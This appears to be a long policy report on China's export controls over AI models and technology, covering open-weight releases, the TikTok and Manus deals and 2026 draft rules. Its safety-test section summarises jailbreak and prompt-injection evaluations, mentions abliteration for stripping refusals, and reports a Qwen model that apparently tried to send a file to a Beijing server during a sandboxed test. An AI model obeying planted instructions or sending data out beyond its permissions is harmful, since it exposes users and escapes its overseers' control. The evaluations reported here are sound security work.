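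The Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* has given economic reasons for open source. In a February 2025 article, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote that DeepSeek was popular because developers could adapt its models without paying the full cost of training. According to the newsletter chinapolicy, a *Qiushi* report of May 2026 called open source a way to "concentrate collective force", since many participants share the cost. Xi Jinping again emphasised open source and AI as a public good at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says the leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but suggests that the consensus on openness may be less durable than they believe. By then officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models for about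 a month, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*.

### Why the releases needed no licence

No control point in the export catalogue mentioned language models, and the closest one, on interactive interfaces, barely applied to them after the ministries narrowed it in 2023. Han Kun called the narrower catalogue good news for AI companies with business abroad. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* notes that the prohibited list included no AI technology. At worst, then, a developer would have missed a licence requirement.

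The licensing procedure is also designed for contracts with known buyers. A developer that posts model weights on Hugging Face negotiates no contract and does not know who will download them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require many chatbots to pass a security assessment, cover services offered to the public in China, not the publication of weights by itself.

Some doubt remained because the broad legal definition of technology export could cover publication, which gives foreigners the weights. In *AI 企业出海（三）* (April 2026), Han Kun lawyers Liu, Jiang and colleagues warned that officials increasingly asked whether a capability had in substance moved abroad. They considered it risky to license weights trained in China to a foreign company, or to install restricted technology on a foreign server in a way that hands over the weights. They did not discuss publication, but if licensing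 a model to one foreign company can be an export, giving it to all of them presumably could be too.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also list catalogue entries that apply to the software around a model. These include source code for compilers that optimise parallel programs, and parallel-processing technology for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second, a speed that a handful of current AI chips together exceeds. On a literal reading, the training software that DeepSeek published in February 2025 was therefore closer to a restricted technology than R1's weights were. No official appears to have raised this, and a prosecution would have been awkward while the State Council was urging companies to publish.

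The catalogue had no exception for technology that its owner makes public. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the October 2026 draft would exempt technology that is already public and give new open releases an automatic licence, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered releases under the interim rules.

### A release cannot be taken back

DeepSeek could not switch R1 off for everyone, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 in June 2026, because people around the world have copies of R1 and may legally share them. Many have also modified their copies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analysed 1,981 American and Chinese open models on one Hugging Face leaderboard, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were versions that other people had adapted.

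Publishing a model therefore gives up whatever the developer's government could have gained by withholding it. Beijing cannot offer Washington access to R1 in return for chips, threaten to cut off American companies that use it, or promise to keep it away from terrorists. A company that has downloaded the model can run it for as long as it likes. Rare earths are different because factories use them up. A magnet maker that runs out of dysprosium has to order more, so China can restrict or increase its supply by slowing or speeding up export licences.

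The government can still control the release of future models. Published weights lose value as better models appear, and a company that has built its products on Qwen will want the next version. China could threaten to stop publishing weights, or offer to continue. Stopping would hurt foreign users only to the extent that the next Chinese model would have been better than other open models, such as OpenAI's and Nvidia's. It would also hurt the Chinese companies whose reputation depends on publishing.

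Open release also reduces what American companies can gain by withholding capabilities, as Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 suggests. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from closed American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not comment. If the researchers are right, Z.ai gave away some capability that American companies had chosen to sell only as a service.

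### What safety tests found

In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, using automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. All 50 succeeded (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*). In the same test, the attacks succeeded 96% of the time on Meta's largest open model and 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview.

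In September 2025, CAISI published a larger study comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that the models handled while working as agents, for example on email. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

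CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs American export controls, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the tests left out any filters in DeepSeek's own service. That is a reasonable way to test an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it gets no filters either. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

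Later Chinese models did better. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

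These results measure only what an attacker can do by prompting. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model on examples of it complying with harmful requests, or find and delete the internal pattern that produces refusals, a method called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

Capability matters more for that reason. CAISI estimates it with a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

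chance that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) reports ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested two months. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen.

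The gap is smaller in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The network attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with the closed models, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

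*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. It never took full control of a program in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights a few days after the assessment.

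Users face other risks from the models themselves. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Stan reports that in October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, said one of Alibaba's open Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

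Chinese authorities acknowledge some of these dangers. The national committee for information security standards published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024. A second version, published a year later, warns that flaws in a widely used base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The framework is guidance, however, and does not require developers to pass a test before publishing. In its paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledges that publishing the weights carries a risk of misuse. The company rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a separate filter.

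### The case for openness

Outsiders can study a model far more thoroughly when its weights are published than when it is available only through an API. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, check its set-up against Z.ai's published scores, and test as much as it liked. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were released. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. AISI also says that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires access to weights.

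The state media account Yuyuan Tantian argues in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that open weights let universities and governments check the safety of leading models they could never build, without having to trust the developer. It notes that testing a model for dangers takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train it. The account was defending the government's export policy, but small countries do have few other ways to examine a leading model without its developer's permission.

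Defenders can also use the models. A hospital or power company can search its own code for flaws without sending the code or its security logs to anyone, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes. It then has to do its own monitoring and access control, which many of the organisations that most need help would struggle to do.

Which side gains more, attackers or defenders, probably depends on timing. AISI regards the months between the release of a closed model and an open one of equal skill as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the closed model to find and fix flaws first. That argument supports publishing models that are some way behind the frontier, but it weakens as the gap closes. It also depends on defenders outside the United States having access to the American models, which Washington briefly blocked in June 2026.

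## 2025 to mid-2026: the sales of TikTok's US business and Manus

The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok sale law on 17 January 2025, two days before ByteDance's deadline. President Trump took office on 20 January, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and renewed that order four times over the following year, although Congress had allowed only one short extension. A sale was close in April 2025, when ByteDance said that any agreement would need approval under Chinese law. Trump told reporters that China had backed away because of his new tariffs and would approve the deal within minutes if he lowered them. If he was right, Beijing was already trying to trade its approval for lower tariffs.

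### From Madrid to the closing

Chinese and American trade negotiators agreed the outline of a new TikTok deal in Madrid on 15 September 2025, a few weeks before the autumn truce. China Daily reported that Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator, presented it as part of a package in which the two sides would settle the TikTok dispute through cooperation, reduce barriers to investment and promote trade.

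Wang Jingtao, deputy director of the internet regulator, said ByteDance would entrust a partner with the user data and content security of TikTok's American business, and would license the use of its algorithm and other intellectual property (CGTN, 2025). He added that the government would "examine and approve" the technology exports and licences involved. According to the Internet Governance Project, the Financial Times quoted an Asian investor who called a licensing deal Beijing's bottom line.

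On 25 September Trump signed an executive order declaring that the planned sale met the act's conditions. ByteDance needed the declaration because the act bars the new owner from cooperating with it on a recommendation algorithm, and licensing the algorithm from ByteDance is close to such cooperation. The best defence of the order is that the new owner would run its own copy of the system without further help from ByteDance. But the act leaves the judgment to the president, so in practice the order settled the question.

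TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told staff in a memo on 18 December that the company had signed binding agreements with the private equity firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, and Oracle (Caixin Global, *ByteDance strikes deal to keep TikTok online in US*, 2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026, one day before Trump's last postponement expired.

### Who owns and runs the American TikTok

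The new company is TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. Silver Lake's press release, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established*, gives the stakes of ByteDance and the three managing investors. BGR's *TikTok Sale Details Emerge* cites Chew's memo for the stake held by existing ByteDance investors. By subtraction, other investors hold the remaining 5%.

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
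| Silver Lake | 15% |
| MGX | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| Other investors | About 5% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's stake is just below 20%, the level at which the act counts a Chinese shareholder as controlling a company. ByteDance and the affiliates of its existing investors together own half of the joint venture, which means that much of the business passed to its existing owners. Some of those investors are American firms, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), so their combined half does not amount to Chinese control.

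The joint venture has seven directors, most of them American. They include Chew and executives from Silver Lake, Oracle, MGX and Susquehanna, an American trading firm. The chief executive, Adam Presser, and the security chief, Will Farrell, came from TikTok. The company grew out of a unit that TikTok had set up to protect American data.

The joint venture protects user data, moderates content, and retrains and tests the recommendation algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's American cloud. Oracle helps it review the source code continually. TikTok's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, and keeps the American app compatible with TikTok elsewhere. ByteDance therefore gave up most of the sensitive functions but kept those that earn revenue. In September 2025, before the terms were final, American media reported that ByteDance would probably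 receive about half of the American business's profits through licence fees and its stake.

The result only partly resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years ago, although Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, says the two look a lot alike. In September 2020 ByteDance offered Oracle and Walmart minority stakes and refused to transfer any algorithm. This time it lost its majority and licensed the technology.

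### What ByteDance licensed

Axios reports that the joint venture licenses the algorithm. *TikTok officially announces the US plan* (2026), by the news service GMT8 Press, reports that ByteDance keeps the intellectual property in the algorithm. The joint venture's press release does not mention a licence from ByteDance.

According to all public accounts, the joint venture uses ByteDance's code and American users' data. It is not publicly known whether the venture also received ByteDance's trained weights, which would have kept the feed close to the original from the first day.

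It is also unclear whether ByteDance's engineers still send improvements. Oracle's continuing review of source code suggests that new code still arrives from outside, since the US company would have less reason to ask Oracle to check code its own staff had written. If so, the deal would be a continuing supply of technical services, which Cui Fan identified in 2020 as the real export. That supply would also be the hardest part of the deal to reconcile with the American act.

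### What China announced

Chinese officials promised a review several times but never announced its result. Three days after the Madrid meeting, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said Beijing would review TikTok's technology export and intellectual property licensing in accordance with law, according to Porylo's *China Will Review TikTok Licence According To Law*. On 25 December, after the parties had signed, another ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, said the government hoped for a solution that complied with Chinese law and balanced the interests involved, according to Xinhua's *China hopes for solution on TikTok compliant with Chinese laws* (2025). Analysts cited in PhoneArena's *TikTok deal in limbo as China goes "not great, not terrible"* read this as acceptance rather than approval.

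State media still reported no decision after the deal closed. *TikTok inks joint venture deal for US operations* (Li, 2026), a China Daily article, repeated the ministry's December remarks and quoted Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, as saying that the parties had found "a viable path" to compliance on data and algorithms.

No export licence for the algorithm appears to have become public. Beijing's commerce bureau seems most likely to have granted one without announcing it. Commerce offices don't normally announce individual licences, and more than four months passed between the Madrid meeting and the closing, which was enough time for the official procedure. Officials may instead have treated the agreement between the two governments as sufficient. They could also have decided that no new export took place, since TikTok had been moving its American systems into Oracle's cloud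 since 2022, but that is hard to reconcile with their repeated promises to review one.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. When it launched, its developers said it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Its value lay in the software that planned the work and called on other programs, and in the engineers who wrote it, rather than in a large model of its own.

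The Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong and his colleagues developed an early version of Manus at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company set up in April 2022. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the company's later moves through official records and press reports. Around 2023 the group set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. The group released Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

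In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and was earning more than $100 million a year from subscriptions. But two of the group's Beijing companies, Beijing Butterfly Effect and Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, were still active in April 2026, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026).

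Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December 2025. The companies did not disclose the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

### The review and the order to unwind

On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said that it would work with other departments to assess Meta's purchase of Manus. It listed the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data export and cross-border mergers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking them. It also said that the government supported mutually beneficial business across borders (Liao 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*).

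On 27 April a different body, the office that reviews foreign investment for national security, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to revoke the acquisition. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence announcement, which gives no reasons.

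The office applies the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. Zhou (2026), a partner at the Chinese law firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign investors must file before taking control of a business in certain important fields, including information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Control means owning more than half of the shares, or having any other way to exert material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

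A full review has three stages:

preliminary review (15 working days) + general review (30) + special review (60) = 105 working days

Officials can extend the last stage. They can clear a deal, with or without conditions, but can prohibit one only after a special review. About 70 working days passed between the ministry's announcement and the order, enough time for the first two stages and part of the third if the review began in early January. If a deal is already complete, the office can order the parties to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so Meta could not appeal to a higher authority or sue.

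### Was a Singapore company a Chinese investment?

The measures apply to foreign investment in China, but Meta had bought a Singapore company. The most likely legal basis for applying them is article 2 of the Foreign Investment Law, which defines foreign investment as activity that a foreign investor carries out in China "directly or indirectly". According to the analysis published by Chambers, officials regarded the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single sequence. On that view, Meta indirectly acquired a business that had started in China, although its legal owner was now abroad. Zhou likewise thinks Chinese regulators would look at who developed a company's technology, and where, before they looked at where the company was registered.

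Both legal commentaries that discuss the order's wording emphasize the word "project". The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus project instead of a company, and takes this as a sign that officials looked past the corporate structure. The Chambers analysis is more cautious but favors a similar reading. But Xinhua's English version has "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the deal under review, an ordinary bureaucratic use of the word. The lawyers' account of the order's legal basis is therefore a reconstruction. It is plausible because no other rule gives that office the power to block a sale, but the office has not confirmed it.

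TechNode reported that the parties had skipped the required declarations for technology export and data transfer, and described core AI algorithms as restricted technology. This description overstates what the export catalogue covered, since an agent that researches markets is neither a recommendation algorithm nor a voice interface specialised for Chinese. According to the Chambers analysis, the public evidence is not enough to determine whether the catalogue covered Manus. The authorities may have found something in the code or data that they have not disclosed. They may also have chosen the security review because it did not require the technology to be on a list.

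### Undoing the sale

In June 2026 Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders tried to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since 29 December, the day Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. By early September the founders were running Manus independently again, but its ownership was still unsettled and there was talk of the Chinese internet company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

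China has no authority over Singapore's company register, so it had to get the companies to comply in other ways. Two Manus executives were reportedly in China, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based there in 2024. Manus told its users only that it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world".

Chinese officials could undo Meta's ownership of Manus more easily than they could take back the knowledge Meta had gained. Its engineers had months to study how Manus worked, and deleting users' data does not remove what they learned. If the order was meant to keep the technology from an American company, it came too late to succeed fully. It was more effective as a warning to other founders, who now know that a buyer may have to give the company back.

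### How a change of owner becomes a technology export

A foreign company can buy a Chinese company's shares without any file crossing the border. As the new owner, it can then order the company to send its code abroad, use the code in foreign products or assign its patents to the foreign headquarters. The State Council's technology import and export regulations count investment as a way technology leaves China, so officials can treat the acquisition itself as the export, as the October 2026 draft controls do.

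Manus does not fit this pattern well, because much of its business had left China before Meta bought it. If the Beijing company transferred its code to the Singapore company in 2025 and the engineers moved with it, that was a transfer out of China, and it would have needed a licence if the catalogue covered the technology. Meta's purchase six months later moved shares from one foreign owner to another. It would count as a technology export only to the extent that the companies still in Beijing held some of the technology, or engineers in China kept supplying it.

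The technology-trade rules do not prevent a developer from exporting technology to its own subsidiary while the technology is obscure and no control point covers it, then selling the subsidiary once the technology has become valuable. By the time officials notice, the technology has already left China. The security review let them intervene in the later sale, but this depended on the contestable claim that the sale was an investment in China. The outbound investment rules of 2026 give them a firmer basis for intervening.

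### Limits on travel

The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 March 2026, while the review was under way, that the authorities had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for now. According to the Chambers analysis, the newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban. When reporters asked the commerce ministry about it on 2 April, the ministry said it was not aware of the situation. No agency has announced a restriction, so the evidence comes from press reports.

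Earlier reports suggest a wider practice. In February 2025 the same newspaper reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them in negotiations. Two weeks later the American technology site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports also relied on unnamed sources, and they describe advice and company rules, which leave fewer public records than a legal order and are harder to challenge.

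Under China's 2012 law on exit and entry, government departments may formally stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the departure could harm national security or interests. Officials can informally advise someone not to leave without making that decision. The September 2026 decree on entry and exit added breaches of the export-control and technology-trade rules as a ground for stopping someone, but officials have not publicly accused any Manus executive of such a breach.

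### The 2026 rules on outbound investment

The State Council approved its Regulations on Outbound Investment, Decree No. 837, on 17 April 2026, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). The approval came ten days before the Manus order, and the decree took effect on 1 July. Officials were working on it before Meta bought Manus, although press coverage such as Cheng (2026), in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*, linked it to the ban. Officials from the justice ministry, the NDRC and the commerce ministry told reporters that the State Council had put legislation on outbound investment in its 2025 work plan and that the justice ministry had held three rounds of consultation with more than 100 organisations. The Manus case may still have influenced the final text.

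The decree covers Chinese companies, other organisations and individuals resident in China who directly or indirectly gain ownership, control or management rights in a foreign business. It applies to financing and guarantees as well as purchases. China Briefing's *China’s New ODI Regulation* (2026) expects the decree to cover offshore holding structures whose status was previously unclear, and notes that officials can now intervene at any stage of an investment, whereas before they mainly checked it at the start.

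Article 13 of China's new outbound investment regulations is one of the two articles that matter most for AI companies. It forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology abroad, or restricted technology without a licence, by sending technical staff to another country, organising people to work there, giving guidance across the border or arranging training. A company that moves its engineers to Singapore can therefore break the rules even if it sends no code. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* gives both articles in Chinese and English.

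As worded, article 13 applies only to technology whose export the state already prohibits or restricts, but the ministries can extend its reach by adding technologies to the catalogue, as they added recommendation algorithms in 2020. The newsletter interprets the article more broadly, as sweeping authority over flows of technology and skilled people, which Beijing could use to stop a foreign company in China from moving its supply chain elsewhere.

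Article 15 sets up a security review for outbound investments that affect or may affect national security, and for the later transfer or disposal of the assets and rights involved. If it had been in force in December 2025, officials would not have had to argue that buying a Singapore company was indirect investment in China. If Beijing Butterfly Effect or a resident founder had built up the Singapore business through outbound investment, selling it to Meta would have been a disposal that officials could review. The law firm commentary published by Conventus Law calls the decree China's clearest legal basis yet for reviewing, restricting and unwinding overseas deals. The decree might still not cover a founder who had settled abroad for good and built the company there with foreign money.

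The fines are small compared with the other penalties. An investor who skips the required approval or filing is fined 0.1% to 0.5% of the investment. One who then refuses to correct this, or who refuses to end a prohibited investment, is fined 0.5% to 1%. On a $5 million investment in a Singapore company, the largest fine would be $50,000. Officials can also confiscate unlawful gains, order the investor to sell its shares and ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. If they treated the proceeds of a later sale as unlawful gains, a founder could lose all the proceeds from a deal like Meta's.

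The NDRC then revised its detailed 2017 rules, and the revision took effect on 1 December 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026). Investors must now report major adverse events more fully, including foreign demands to hand over technology or dispose of stakes, according to China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026). The NDRC complained that a small number of countries had made such demands of Chinese investors. ByteDance had faced such a demand in the United States. Another company in its position would have to report the demand, and the sale could go to a security review under article 15. Articles 24 and 25 of the decree also allow China to retaliate against governments, companies and individuals behind measures it considers discriminatory.

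### What China was offered

China could secure benefits for both ByteDance and the government in return for approving the TikTok deal. ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm, a fifth of the new company, the American advertising business and income from the licence. The government got a promise of fewer barriers to investment, made during talks that led to the truce. Porylo's *Tik-Tok Deal To Pave Way For Trump China Trip* reports that Henry Wang, a former Chinese government adviser, called the deal a goodwill gesture that would help prepare for a meeting between the two presidents, because TikTok mattered to Trump's appeal among young voters.

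Blocking the licence was also a poor option for Beijing, because Trump could then have let the ban take effect. ByteDance would have lost its largest foreign market by revenue, and China would have gained nothing. Blocking the Manus sale had no comparable downside, because Manus could return to its founders and keep its customers.

Meta offered to pay Manus's founders and investors, some of them American, but offered the Chinese state nothing. No report suggests that Washington offered a concession or otherwise tried to save the purchase. The deal would also have given Meta the whole business, including the software and the engineers able to improve it, whereas ByteDance only licensed its algorithm.

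These differences support two explanations for the opposite outcomes. Beijing may have been bargaining, approving the deal that came with concessions and blocking the one that did not. Or it may consistently prefer to let foreigners use Chinese technology without owning it. The investor's remark about a licensing deal and the role of a licence in the official Madrid terms both support the second explanation. But the review rules allow officials to clear a deal with conditions, and there is no sign that they offered Meta a licence instead of the purchase. Two cases are too few to tell the explanations apart, and both motives probably played a part.

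The procedure was also flexible. Under the licensing rules, ByteDance should have had a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations, but the governments agreed the main terms first and promised a review afterwards. The catalogue clearly covered the technology, but the public never learned how officials applied it. With Manus, the public learned the outcome and which body made the decision, but outside lawyers had to infer the reasons and even the legal link to China. Published rules gave officials the power to act in both cases, but a buyer could not have predicted the result from them.

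American officials also had wide discretion. Trump left the TikTok law unenforced for a year, far longer than the extension Congress had allowed, and accepted an algorithm licence that Congress had apparently meant to rule out. The American and Chinese systems differ more in whether decisions are explained and can be challenged. The Chambers analysis notes that Congress published its reasons for the TikTok law and ByteDance could contest it up to the Supreme Court, while the Manus parties received a one-sentence decision without reasons and could not appeal.

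After the order, Chinese officials tried to reassure investors. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* reports that Li Chao, the NDRC's spokesman, said the commission had never required Chinese technology firms to refuse foreign investment. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a state media commentary, said AI companies could still expand abroad. Neither Li nor the commentary specified how much of a company's research, staff or data must remain in China before officials treat its sale as a Chinese matter. Decree 837 gives officials clearer power over such sales, but its test is whether a deal "may affect" national security, which is no easier for a founder to judge in advance.

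## July to December 2026: draft controls on AI models

On 21 July 2026, three months after the Manus order, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were asking AI and chip companies how to tighten export controls on advanced technology. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

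The talks had begun in June and covered both open and closed models, according to Gradient Flow. China's planning agency was also involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only public written proposal came from a round table of legal scholars and had no official status.

Officials began preparing a draft in the first half of the year, before the press noticed, and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies, according to an October report by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state television. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who joined the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that the wording of some AI entries had kept changing to follow the industry, and that the published version met many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian had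 reason to present the process as friendly to business, but the outcome fits that description. Officials did not adopt the harshest option reported in July, and under the draft, companies could still publish even their best models.

### Forty technologies

The two ministries published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 of 2026. They proposed to add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar manufacturing and five biomedicine. The catalogue had 134 items after the 2023 revision, so this would be a large addition, though the ministries may group several technologies under one entry.

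The AI technologies fall under four headings: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Officials and state media have described these:

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data | Models trained on important data; models above a threshold of compute, size or capability |
| Agents | High-performance agents built only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set level of performance |
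| Chips | None described | Design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips; 3D flash memory |
| Voice and information | None described | AI information processing; voiceprint recognition |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven creation and alteration of malicious code | AI-assisted search for software flaws |

Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists the prohibited model and agent entries, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the chip and voice entries.

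An agent's category depends on its purpose. A capable agent for general office work would need a licence, while the same technology adapted mainly for a power grid operator or a ministry could not leave China at all. The official phrase for such users, "national critical information infrastructure", most naturally refers to China's own infrastructure, in which case the ban would protect agents that know how Chinese systems work. If it also includes infrastructure abroad, Chinese companies could not sell a specialised agent to a foreign electricity company.

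In a 2.5D chip the processor and its memory sit side by side on a shared base, while in a 3D chip they are stacked. Both arrangements move data faster than separate chips on a circuit board, which helps designers who cannot use the most advanced factories. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the controls also cover the high-speed links between chips, or between machines, in large AI clusters. Huawei sells systems that connect hundreds of its Ascend chips in this way to make up for each chip's lower speed. China trails the United States in AI chips overall, so officials have apparently picked the parts of the field where foreign companies might want Chinese know-how. One piece of evidence for this is a February 2025 report in Korean media that Samsung had licensed flash memory patents from the Chinese memory maker YMTC.

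The draft covers technology rather than goods. The ministry told reporters in published answers that products made with the listed technologies fall outside it, so Huawei could sell a finished cluster abroad but would need a licence to pass on the design of the links. Solar is a partial exception, because the ministries also listed a few key machines that embody the controlled processes. In 2023 they dropped a proposed entry on silicon wafers after solar companies objected, but wafer manufacturing is now back on the list.

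### The cyber entries

The ministry's safety argument was mostly about the cyber entries. Its spokesperson said that AI able to write and alter malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to get past security defences. If "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained such technology, it could harm the security of China and of humanity. AsiaOne connects this with Anthropic's Mythos models, whose hacking abilities worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

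The ministries proposed a ban on exporting malicious code because it has few legitimate buyers abroad. They proposed licences for software that finds security flaws because it is useful to anyone who has to fix them, and a licence would let officials approve a sale to a foreign security company. China already forbids people to give information about undisclosed flaws to most foreign organisations, and the draft would extend control to the tools that find them.

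This separation works for a dedicated tool but poorly for a general-purpose model, which may be able to do both kinds of work. Under the draft, an official could classify a model with the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an ordinary large model, as flaw-finding technology or, on the strictest view, as prohibited technology. A developer could export a restricted model under an automatic licence but could not export a prohibited one. The ministry's answers do not address how these entries apply to general-purpose models. Officials presumably do not mean to ban every strong coding model, so the ban most likely applies to systems built for attack, but a cautious developer would want written confirmation.

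### Compute, size and the global top ten

A model trained without any sensitive data can still count as restricted in three ways, and meeting one test is enough:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- it has more than 2 trillion weights;
- its capability is among the ten best in the world.

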